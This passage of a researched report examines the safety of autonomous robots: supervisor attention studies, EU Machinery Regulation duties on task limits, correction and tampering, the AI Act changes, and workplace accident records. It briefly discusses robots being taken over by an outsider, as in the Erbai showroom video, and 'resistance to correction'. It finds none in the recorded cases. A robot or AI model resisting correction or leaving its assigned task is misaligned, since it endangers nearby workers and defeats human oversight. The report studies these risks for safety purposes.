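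A lost connection may have made this worse. Experts suspected that the power cut had also interrupted mobile service between the cars and the remote centres, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, who studies driverless vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Some stopped taxis also blocked one another, according to Stanford CIS, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

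Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and later changed their software so they could cross such junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. The software change should reduce the number of requests, but it also means the cars make more of these decisions without a person.

A warehouse could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a fallen rack stops 11 tote robots at once and each needs two minutes of help, the last one waits 20 minutes.

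### Attention, trust and takeover time

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, came from problems the operator had not noticed. Drones waiting while the operator dealt with another one were delayed by an average of 35 seconds. Including all the delays in the fan-out formula reduced the estimated number of drones per person by between 36% and 67%. The reduction was smallest in the version with the 30-second veto, so more automation lessened the problem but did not remove it.

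One version of the software recommended schedule changes to spread out the work. Operators who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. A warehouse robot can also wait more safely than a drone over a defended target. But unnoticed problems could last longer in a warehouse, because a robot that delivers totes to the wrong bench keeps working without alerting anyone.

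The best recent evidence on alerts comes from a real robot. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people, most of them novices, supervise a Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check objects that the robot had detected, which kept them from watching it all the time. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions with different alerts:

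| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned system raised one when the robot seemed unlikely to recover by itself and a person seemed likely to help. It interrupted people less than the rules did and let the robot explore more, but it was designed to detect a robot that had stopped making progress. A robot taking the packers' walkway is still making progress, so a warehouse would need different alerts to catch it.

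Experience also affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could help it once in each. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to solve the problem itself. Waiting saves effort when a robot is stuck in an empty tunnel but could be dangerous near people, so training should teach warehouse supervisors to recognize which problems can wait.

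These studies provide little evidence about vigilance over a whole shift, since their sessions lasted between ten minutes and half an hour. Cummings and Mitchell note that people also lose track of a situation when they have too little to do, because they become bored or complacent. Supervisors could therefore become less reliable as robots improve, since someone whose robots need help once a week has little reason to keep looking at the screen and gets little practice at helping.

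There is less evidence on over-trust. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) tested how people working out a code responded to a robot dog that was either competent or not, and either attentive or not. Its subtitle indicates that people can trust an attentive robot even when it is wrong. The participants worked beside one robot and did not have to supervise it, so the result may not apply to a control room. In the Spot study, people rated the two kinds of alert almost equally useful, although the learned alerts led to useful help more often. Supervisors may therefore be poor judges of how far to rely on an alert, but with only 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

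Taking over from a robot and solving its problem can take more than a minute. In the Spot study, the robot took an average of 14 seconds to start exploring effectively again after a fixed-rule alert and 11 seconds after a learned one, a difference that could be due to chance. Pilots in *FleetScape* needed about 38 seconds to deal manually with a collision warning or a lost position signal, including 5 seconds to understand the situation. Cummings and Mitchell's operators took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting a drone with a problem to sending it a solution. These times include solving the problem, so pressing a stop button would be quicker. But a tote robot that kept moving at 1.2 m/s would travel 13 m in 11 seconds, so it should stop before it asks for help.

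### The supervisory function in section 3.2.4

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation covers the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, which includes the tote robot but not a fixed arm. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information from a distance and give a few orders.

The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. This would let the shift leader send the tote robot to a parking bay but not to bench 4, because that would need a new mission. The supervisor may not use the function to steer the machine either. The regulation treats a person who guides a machine by remote control as a driver, who is subject to other requirements.

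The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must warn of dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The supervisory function may accept orders only while the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras. Read literally, this rule also covers the order to stop, so a supervisor whose camera had failed couldn't order the robot to stop. The robot should therefore stop by itself when the camera picture is lost.

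A robot must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. This prevents an employer from switching the function off and leaving the robots running. It also means a network failure could halt a whole fleet.

An active supervisory function doesn't guarantee that the supervisor is attentive. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor need not watch constantly. Section 3.2.4 sets no response time or maximum number of machines per person. An employer could probably meet the section's wording with 11 robots per supervisor and an average wait of more than four minutes.

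However, the regulation requires the machine's own control system to perform the safety functions, even when the machine is carrying out a remote order. Immediate protection therefore doesn't depend on the supervisor.

### Does a human in the loop make a robot safe?

People often say a robot is safe because it has a "human in the loop", someone who can approve or interrupt what it does. There is good evidence that people can help a robot in difficulty. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations from their simulations, once with a person's help and once without, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. A person can also recognise a problem that no rule covers, such as a puddle of solvent in the lane.

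A supervisor can help only after noticing a problem, and only if there is enough time to act. No supervisor can react fast enough when a packer steps out in front of the robot, so the scanner and the safety controller have to handle that. Supervision is much better suited to a blocked lane, a doubtful label or an unusual order, where the robot can wait while someone decides what to do. Employers shouldn't use supervision to justify a weaker safety function, especially since supervisors get tired and their reliability can't be rated with a performance level.

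Alarms help supervisors notice problems, but in the Spot study, more than a third of even the learned alerts led to no useful help. Unhelpful alerts, like needless requests for approval, make supervisors more likely to stop reading them. Alerts about people or forbidden areas should therefore look and sound different from alerts about late deliveries.

If a supervisor doesn't reply within, say, 30 seconds, a default stop keeps the robot where it is or sends it to an approved waiting place. The robot never treats silence as permission. However, as the power cut in San Francisco showed, a stopped machine can block a road, and in a warehouse it can block a fire exit. A humanoid also needs to stop in a posture it can hold safely. Employers should choose the waiting places in advance and test what happens when the whole fleet uses them at once.

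Workers near the robot also need the right to halt it without asking the supervisor first. A packer may see the robot enter the walkway while the supervisor is looking at another screen. The packer at bench 3 can also see that the tote is labelled 471. Packers must be able to reach a stop button, and must not lose pay or get into trouble for late deliveries after a false alarm.

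## Duties of manufacturers, integrators and employers

A packer who presses a robot's stop button relies on the manufacturer that designed the stop circuit, the integrator that decided where to put the buttons, and the employer that has to keep testing them. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation sets the duties of manufacturers and integrators from 20 January 2027. Older directives on workplace safety set the employer's duties.

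### From intended use to the first shift

The manufacturer first defines the robot's intended use, which is the use described in its instructions. The European Union also requires manufacturers to plan for misuse that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a packer might ride on the tote robot or cover its scanner to keep it from stopping again.

The risk assessment lists what could hurt someone and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must remove the hazard through design if possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about any remaining risk.

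Suppose the tote robot passes a blind corner 400 times a day, and a packer steps out half a metre ahead of it once in 2,000 passes, or about once every five days. As in the earlier example, the robot stops in time at 1 m/s but not at 2 m/s. Moving the walkway would remove the hazard. If the building doesn't allow that, the safety controller can limit the robot to 1 m/s near the corner. A warning sign can't replace either measure.

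A robot arm without a tool or a specific task is legally "partly completed machinery", and its maker can assess only part of the risk. The integrator that combines an arm, a base and a gripper into a tote robot counts as the manufacturer of the complete machine. It must assess the combination, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and keep the technical documents for at least ten years. If a warehouse operator's engineers build the robot for the operator's own use, the operator takes on these duties. Most manufacturers may check their own designs, but some categories of machine need a check by a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved.

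Before the first shift, the integrator should validate the installed robot by testing, in the building where it will work, whether it stays within the limits set in the risk assessment. For example, the integrator should measure the robot's stopping distance on the warehouse floor with a full tote.

Under the EU directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC), employers must provide suitable equipment, maintain it and train the people who use it. If the equipment's safety depends on how the integrator installed it, a competent person must inspect it before first use. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible for users to test the safety functions. A monthly test of the tote robot's stop would find the dead circuit, which goes unnoticed during ordinary deliveries.

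Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its robot doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the robot endangers people, the manufacturer must also immediately inform the authorities in every member state where it sold the robot. The regulation doesn't require employers to report near misses to the manufacturer, so the purchase contract should, because a fault found in one warehouse may exist in every other warehouse that uses the same robot.

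### A new model, gripper or route

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot at work takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either an additional measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough, or a new guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the existing safety control system.

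| Change to the tote robot | What to reassess | A case that would probably make the warehouse the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| New model in the task controller | The actions it can now request, the speed and space limits, and the staged tests | Another firm's controller drives the robot backwards, so the robot needs a rear scanner wired into its safety controller |
| New gripper | Contact force and pressure, weight, braking distance, and whether the load blocks the scanner | The gripper lifts totes so high that the base needs ballast |
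| New route | Zones, blind corners, slopes, and who walks there | The route runs along a loading dock, so the robot needs a sensor that detects the edge and stops it |

Many changes do not meet the test for a substantial modification. If the manufacturer planned to send out a retrained controller every month, the update is not a substantial modification, and the manufacturer remains responsible for it. The test also covers only safety, so a new model would not meet it just because it takes the wrong tote twice as often.

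Employers therefore need their own change control, covering more changes than the legal test does. Someone other than the person making the change should approve it, and the record should name the versions of the model, gripper and map that engineers tested together. A warehouse with two models, three grippers and four routes has 24 combinations, and a successful pilot of one is little evidence of how a robot will behave with a longer gripper or on a steeper ramp. Engineers can rule out some combinations by locking each gripper to one model.

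### Staying within the defined task

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III is the nearest thing in the Machinery Regulation to a legal duty to keep a robot within its assigned task. Part of it applies to machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must meet three requirements:

- They must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
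- They must allow the recording of data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems, which has to remain available for a year.
- They must make it possible to correct the machine at all times, so that it stays inherently safe.

The regulation does not define "defined task". Presumably the manufacturer sets the task by stating the robot's intended use. If the instructions describe that use only as moving goods in warehouses, almost any delivery is within the task. A narrower description that names zones, loads and operators would make the rule more effective.

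A robot's wrong delivery may not breach the requirements, because they apply only where the corresponding hazard exists. A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. Driving down a walkway used by packers is clearly hazardous, but taking the wrong tote probably isn't if both totes contain machine parts. If the totes contain medicines, a wrong delivery could damage a patient's health, though lawyers might dispute whether the hazard is the machine or the medicine.

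No manufacturer can prove that a learned controller will never request an action outside its task. Under European Union rules, when the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the design must still come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that a low error rate meets this requirement if a safety controller and an authorisation gate could block many of the remaining errors.

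The one-year record covers safety decisions, so it need not show why the planner chose bench 4. Its only purpose is to let a national authority check that the machine complies. An employer who wants to investigate wrong deliveries needs a separate log. For control systems in general, section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and safety software versions, covering the five years after each upload.

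The requirement that people can correct the machine "at all times" does not specify who may do so or how quickly. It must hold during network outages, so a robot that takes corrections only from a distant data centre would probably not comply. Section 1.2.1 also forbids anything that prevents a machine from stopping once commanded to, including a planner that can block the command. It forbids hazardous changes to settings by operators or by the machine itself, even while it is learning. The tote robot therefore may not learn to shorten its own protective field, though it may learn a better grip.

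### Protection against tampering

Section 1.1.9 covers tampering, which the regulation calls corruption. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the robot needs to comply with the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The robot must be able to show which safety-related software is installed, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, legitimate or not.

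Suppose a technician shortens the tote robot's protective field because the robot keeps stopping. A checksum would reveal that someone had changed the setting, and individual logins would show who. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the method. Section 1.2.1 adds that control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders, so a manufacturer can't disregard a known method of attack just because someone else would be committing the crime.

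Many of the position papers sent to the European Commission asked it to delay these rules until they fitted the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The Commission's draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), report that the Commission did not foresee a delay. The matching standard, EN 50742, was due in October 2026, which would give manufacturers about three months to apply it. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group approved a provisional chapter of official guidance on tampering in November 2026, though it is not legally binding.

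### Does a frozen model evolve?

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Most models at work have frozen weights, which change only when somebody installs an update. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and people disagree about whether a frozen model has it.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the law covers unpredictable behaviour that comes from training, whether or not the training continues after the sale. Its list of covered systems includes pre-trained neural networks and controllers trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. The company would profit from more certification, but its point about risk is sound, because a frozen model in an unfamiliar aisle can surprise its engineers as much as one that is still learning.

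The regulation's wording favours a narrower reading, in which not all machine learning counts as self-evolving. Its list of products that need a notified body refers to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and "self-evolving" would be redundant if it applied to all machine learning. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. The rules on risk assessment mention an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that is foreseeable when the machine goes on the market, which suggests a change after the sale.

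The difference in practice depends on what the model does:

| Part of the tote robot | If frozen models count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen planner with no safety function | The robot must stay within its defined task, and the manufacturer checks this itself | Only the general rules apply, and the manufacturer checks these itself |
| Frozen people-detecting camera, sold separately as a safety device | Needs a notified body | Needs a notified body unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
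| The same camera system, built in by the robot's manufacturer | Needs a notified body | The manufacturer checks it itself |
| People-detecting camera that keeps learning at work | Needs a notified body | Needs a notified body |

The third row matters most because a manufacturer could avoid an outside check by building its own camera system into the robot. Even where a check is compulsory, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) recommends that notified bodies assess only the embedded learning system and leave the rest of the machine to the manufacturer.

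Under the narrow reading, the explicit duty to stay within the defined task would not apply to the planner in the first row. The general rule that errors in control logic must not create hazards would still cover the packers' walkway.

The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, but it suits robots that receive a retrained model every month poorly, because their behaviour evolves over the year even though no single model changes itself. The Commission's guide could settle how most firms apply the phrase, but in October 2026 its editors had not yet fully agreed on their draft about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions. Until the guide settles this, a cautious manufacturer would design for the wide reading, which for a planner mainly means enforcing the task's limits outside the model.

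### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems were originally going to apply directly to AI in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B.

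The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's requirements for AI in products now start on the same date, so machinery manufacturers get no extra time if the Commission meets its deadline.

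These requirements will cover only high-risk AI. In machinery, that means AI that is a safety component or is itself a machine, and only if the law also requires an outside assessment. The dispute over frozen models therefore affects these rules too. On the narrow reading, the built-in camera would not need assessment by a notified body, and the new AI requirements probably would not apply to it either.

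Lawmakers justified the move mainly by the risk of overlapping rules. One example in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) is a vision system that detects people. The manufacturer might have had to assess the system under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. A single set of rules written for machines should be cheaper to follow and easier to interpret consistently.

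On testing, the case is weaker than it looks, because the notified bodies had already agreed that one of them could check a machine against the AI Act's requirements without also becoming a full notified body for AI. A manufacturer could therefore have used one body for both the machinery rules and the AI Act, though it would still have had to satisfy both.

More than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the EU's wider digital package in November 2025 as a rollback of people's rights. For people who work beside robots, the clearest loss is in employers' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to assign competent people to oversee it. The list of articles that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26, and the Machinery Regulation governs products rather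 than their use.

Packers keep some say because the EU's framework directive on safety at work still requires employers to consult workers about new technology. The AI Act also still classes some software that manages workers as high-risk, with requirements that apply from 2 December 2027. If the tote robot's fleet software also rated the packers' performance, that function could come under the Act.

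Critics also object that the Commission will write the new requirements through delegated acts, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block but not amend. EUROGIP says the purpose is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but adds that the effect depends on what those acts contain. However, the European Union has committed itself to a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and critics can judge the drafts against that commitment.

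### Which standards count during the changeover

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following a cited standard remains voluntary.

About 800 standards have this status under the Machinery Directive, which the regulation replaces. They include the 2011 European versions of ISO 10218. The status does not carry over to newer editions, so a manufacturer that follows the 2025 edition has to check whether the Commission has cited it.

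The Directive's list of harmonised standards does not carry over to the regulation. In April, the European Commission reported that experts were reviewing about 670 existing standards for citation under the regulation, but it had not yet published its first decision citing any. It planned to attach restrictions where an old standard omits new requirements, such as those on AI. In August, EUROGIP wrote that no harmonised standard for AI was available under the regulation. Until one is, manufacturers of high-risk AI may rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act, once the Commission has cited them.

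Manufacturers must still assess the risks in the meantime. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also to consider the state of science and technology. ISO 10218 therefore remains the obvious starting point for a robot arm, whether or not it provides a presumption of conformity.

Some old standards may also need more than an added restriction. ISO is revising ISO 12100, the basic standard for risk assessment, and France told the April meeting that the draft conflicts with the regulation. The draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, while France reads the regulation as requiring a physical barrier. Some participants disagreed that guards should be the only acceptable solution, but the group agreed that the draft needed improvement.

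The law that applies to a robot depends on when that individual robot first goes on the EU market. A tote robot placed on the market on 19 January 2027 comes under the Directive, and dealers can resell it later. An identical robot placed on the market the next day must meet the Regulation. Certificates issued under the Directive stay valid until they expire, but the Commission says manufacturers must still show compliance with any new requirements that apply. They can do this with a supplementary certificate limited to AI, cybersecurity or both.

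### The United States and Japan

In the United States, employers bear most of the legal duty. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

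Some general OSHA standards also apply to robots. They require employers to guard machines and to isolate and lock off energy before maintenance. Employers must retrain workers in the lock-off procedure when a change to a machine creates a new hazard, as adding a gripper with its own compressed-air supply might. They must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. A robot taking the wrong tote without hurting anyone does not trigger any of these duties.

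The Association for Advancing Automation publishes ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The standard is voluntary, but an employer who ignores it takes a legal risk, because OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. Manufacturers don't need OSHA's approval to sell a robot, but an injured worker may be able to sue them under product-liability law.

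In Japan, Article 150-4 of the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to install a fence or take an equivalent measure where contact with a working robot could endanger someone. Employers must also give special training to people who teach or inspect robots. These rules exempt robots whose most powerful motor is rated at 80 watts or less. In 2013, the labour ministry clarified that a more powerful robot may work beside people without a fence if a risk assessment finds that it poses no danger. A new gripper or route can invalidate that finding, so the employer has to repeat the assessment before the robot goes back to work.

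## What accident records and incidents show

In one kind of accident that recurs throughout the records, someone goes to fix a problem near a robot and the robot moves. Fences and lock-off procedures are meant to prevent this. Researchers have studied such accidents through death records, insurance claims and reports to labour inspectors. These sources don't include cases where a robot takes the wrong tote without hurting anyone.

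### Deaths and injuries

The fullest count of deaths comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency for workplace safety research. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved.

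Three other studies cover injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) is based on the severe injury reports that American employers must file with OSHA. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses official accident reports from South Korea. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries.

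| Records | Cases | Type of robot | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 stationary, 7 mobile | A robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker in 32 cases; at least 24 deaths happened during maintenance |
| US severe injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 stationary, 23 mobile | Stationary robots mainly severed fingers and fractured heads and torsos; mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet |
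| South Korean injuries, 2009–2019 | 369 | Not given | 52% of accidents trapped or crushed someone and 36% were collisions; 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation |
| Ohio insurance claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 fixed, 64 mobile, 75 unclear | 58% involved contact with an object or equipment, 21% overexertion and 11% a fall, slip or trip |

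The US and Korean figures for maintenance are closer than they look, because the two studies classify some similar work differently. Layne counts clearing a jam as maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 cases where the description gives the type of maintenance, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Lee and colleagues count similar work as operation if the worker removed something without stopping the robot properly. In both countries, people seem to have been in most danger when they were trying to get normal work going again after a problem.

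Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone went into a dangerous place. They trace much of this behaviour to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. The label "unsafe behaviour" also leaves out the role of safeguards, since a worker can walk up to a moving arm only if the fence, gate or scanner allows it.

In 202 of the Ohio claims, the robot had no power, and some of the overexertion claims came from people who strained themselves lifting robot parts. Suresh and colleagues class 76% of the claims as involving collaboration between a worker and a robot. This probably means that the worker and the robot were doing the same job, such as welding. It can't mean that most of the robots were light arms designed to work beside people, because claims were already common in 2001, years before such arms were widely sold.

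### What the records miss

The number of deaths depends on what counts as a robot. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, NIOSH researchers had earlier found at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne thinks his keywords missed some cases. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" lists 20 cases from January 2019 to February 2024. Nine were deaths, but one of those was from natural causes, and another entry is about an electrical burn.

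Insurance records leave out many of the largest factories, which insure themselves. Layne found six robot-related deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, while Ohio insurance claims for 2001 to 2020 include only one. The different dates may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

None of the four studies has data on the hours people spent near robots, so none can give an hourly injury rate. Deaths in Layne's study stayed level, between seven and nine in each five-year period from 1998, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The risk per robot therefore probably fell. In Ohio, yearly claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they lacked reliable employee numbers. If half as many insured people worked near robots in 2020 as in 2001, claims would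 have fallen about as much without any improvement in safety.

Injury databases also have no standard code for robots and don't describe in detail how an accident happened, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. Full investigations include those details, but they are rare. When Washington State investigated a robot-related death, NIOSH's database of investigations held only two others, according to Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019).

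Accident records don't include near misses, because insurers and inspectors have nothing to record when no one is hurt. An employer who wants to know how often people walk into a running robot cell has to count the protective stops and gate openings itself.

### Three deaths, step by step

On 25 January 1979, the automated stock system at a Ford factory in Michigan was malfunctioning, so Robert Williams, aged 25, had to fetch parts by hand. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that Williams climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. Layne adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found Williams for 30 minutes.

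Nothing kept the vehicles still while a person was in the rack. They were still switched on, and Posch mentions no sensor that could have detected Williams. If he had first locked off their power, they could not have moved.

Official researchers took some years to begin studying such deaths. NIOSH first investigated one in 1984. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) described what was apparently the same case in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, presenting it as the first publicly documented robot death in the United States.

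The second death happened on 29 March 2018. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes it and links to OSHA's record. A 63-year-old worker went into a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart them to check that the problem was gone. The worker watched two complete cycles without incident, then stepped into one robot's station during the third. The robot came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig (a device that holds parts in place), where a probe pierced the skull.

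The account does not identify which barrier failed. If the worker was watching from inside the cell, somebody had restarted the robots while the worker was in there. If the worker was outside and walked back in, the interlock or light curtain that should have stopped the robots was absent, bypassed or broken. Either way, the robots were running their normal cycle with someone in reach. Enabling devices and reduced speed are meant for this kind of check. If the worker had walked out unharmed after the second cycle, the failure would not appear in any injury record.

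The most recent of the three deaths shows that a working interlock is not always enough to protect workers. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robot's enclosure to work on a sensor, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as he went in. While he was cleaning, a co-worker who didn't know he was there reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him.

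The entrance sensors could detect someone going in, but evidently nothing detected that he was still inside. His own padlock on the power switch would have prevented the restart. A scanner covering the enclosure floor, or a reset button placed where the person pressing it could see the whole enclosure, might also have prevented it.

### The same mistakes in other accidents

Regina Elsea died in much the same way in Alabama in 2016. The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023) reports that she and three co-workers went into a cell at the car-parts maker Ajin USA to clear a sensor fault, and a robot started up and crushed her. OSHA cited the company for letting workers enter without shutting the cell down and securing its stored energy. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty, and the court ordered it to pay US$1.5 million in fines and restitution.

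According to ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot*, the head of OSHA at the time blamed Hyundai and Kia's production targets, which often required suppliers' staff to work six or seven days a week. Temporary workers like Elsea seem to need particular attention, since 98 of the Ohio claims came from agency staff in factories. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often don't know the workplace well and get too little safety training.

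In February 2019, a worker looking for a fault in a laser went into a machine and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm then ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record. A closed door normally means no one is inside, so the interlock no longer protected the worker.

Other workers have entered a robot's area without using the gate. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence instead of opening it, which would have cut the robot's power. According to Posch, he then accidentally switched the robot on while it was in manual mode, and it crushed him. His colleagues didn't know how to stop it.

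In the 1984 case, a die-cast operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes how the back of the robot pinned him against a safety pole. He had 15 years' experience in his job and, according to Posch, had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He apparently thought the area behind the robot was safe.

Three other investigated accidents were similar. In Nebraska in 1999, a 23-year-old's foot tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform came down on his head, according to NIOSH. Michigan's investigation programme, MIFACE, found that a gantry robot (one that moves along overhead rails) struck and killed a 29-year-old during its automatic cycle in 2001. In the Washington State case, which Layne also describes, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker while he was removing debris from it.

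### Humanoids in public

The two humanoid mishaps mentioned earlier happened in front of customers and spectators, not in factories. In one, a robot danced out of control in a California restaurant, and in the other, a robot's kick hit a child in China. Mint gives no cause for either.

The kick may not have been a malfunction. Performing robots often play back a recorded routine, and if the child came too close during a programmed kick, the robot was following its program, as the factory robots above were. The relevant safeguard would then be whatever should have kept spectators out of reach. If the robot kicked while trying to regain its balance, the fault would lie in its software or in the decision to let it perform so close to children. Only the robot's log or an investigation could establish what caused the kick, and the same is true of the dance.

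In mid-2026, the humanoid makers said they knew of no serious injury or death. They have an interest in saying so, and they may not hear about every injury at a customer's site. But a death would be hard to hide, so they were probably right about deaths up to then.

Accident records provide much less evidence about the safety of humanoids. Agility's Digit robots have worked about 65,000 hours for customers, more than most humanoids. If nobody suffered a serious injury in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one serious injury per 21,700 hours. At that rate, a hundred humanoids each working 2,000 hours a year would seriously injure about nine people a year. The Digit robots also spent nearly all of their hours behind barriers, so their record doesn't show what happens when people work beside a humanoid that might fall on them.

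### The robots that left a showroom

A video that spread around the world in November 2024 seems to show robots walking off the job. In a Shanghai showroom, a small robot named Erbai approaches a group of larger robots and asks whether they are working overtime. One answers that it never gets off work. Erbai invites them to come home with it, and they follow it out the door.

Erbai's maker, a company in Hangzhou, later said it had arranged the scene as a test with the owner of the larger robots, and that its developers had written some of the instructions in advance, including the call to go home. If so, the owner had agreed to the departure and the robots were following a command. The company benefited from the publicity, so its description of how much was unscripted deserves some caution, but it had little reason to invent the owner's consent.

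The video would be more worrying if the owner had not agreed, because an outsider would then have taken over the robots. A signed mission and an authorisation gate should prevent that. Even so, a takeover would not be evidence that the robots wanted to leave.

### Did the robots leave their tasks?

The table sorts the ten industrial accidents, the two humanoid incidents and the showroom video by the five ways a robot can leave its task.

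| Way of leaving the task | Cases |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | Possibly the restaurant dance and the kick |
| Misread instruction | None |
| Unapproved means | None |
| Takeover by an outsider | None; the showroom video would count if the owner had not agreed |
| Resistance to correction | None |
| Did not leave the task, as far as the accounts show | Williams 1979, Urada 1981, die-cast operator 1984, Nebraska 1999, Michigan 2001, Washington forklift, Elsea 2016, the 2018 death, the 2019 injury, the 2024 death |

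In six of the ten industrial accidents (1979, 1984, 1999, 2001, 2018 and 2024), the robot was doing what it was programmed to do. Urada's robot responded to a control that he had operated by accident. The accounts of the other three contain no explanation of what set the robot moving and no mention of a fault in it. The most likely cause is an ordinary restart.

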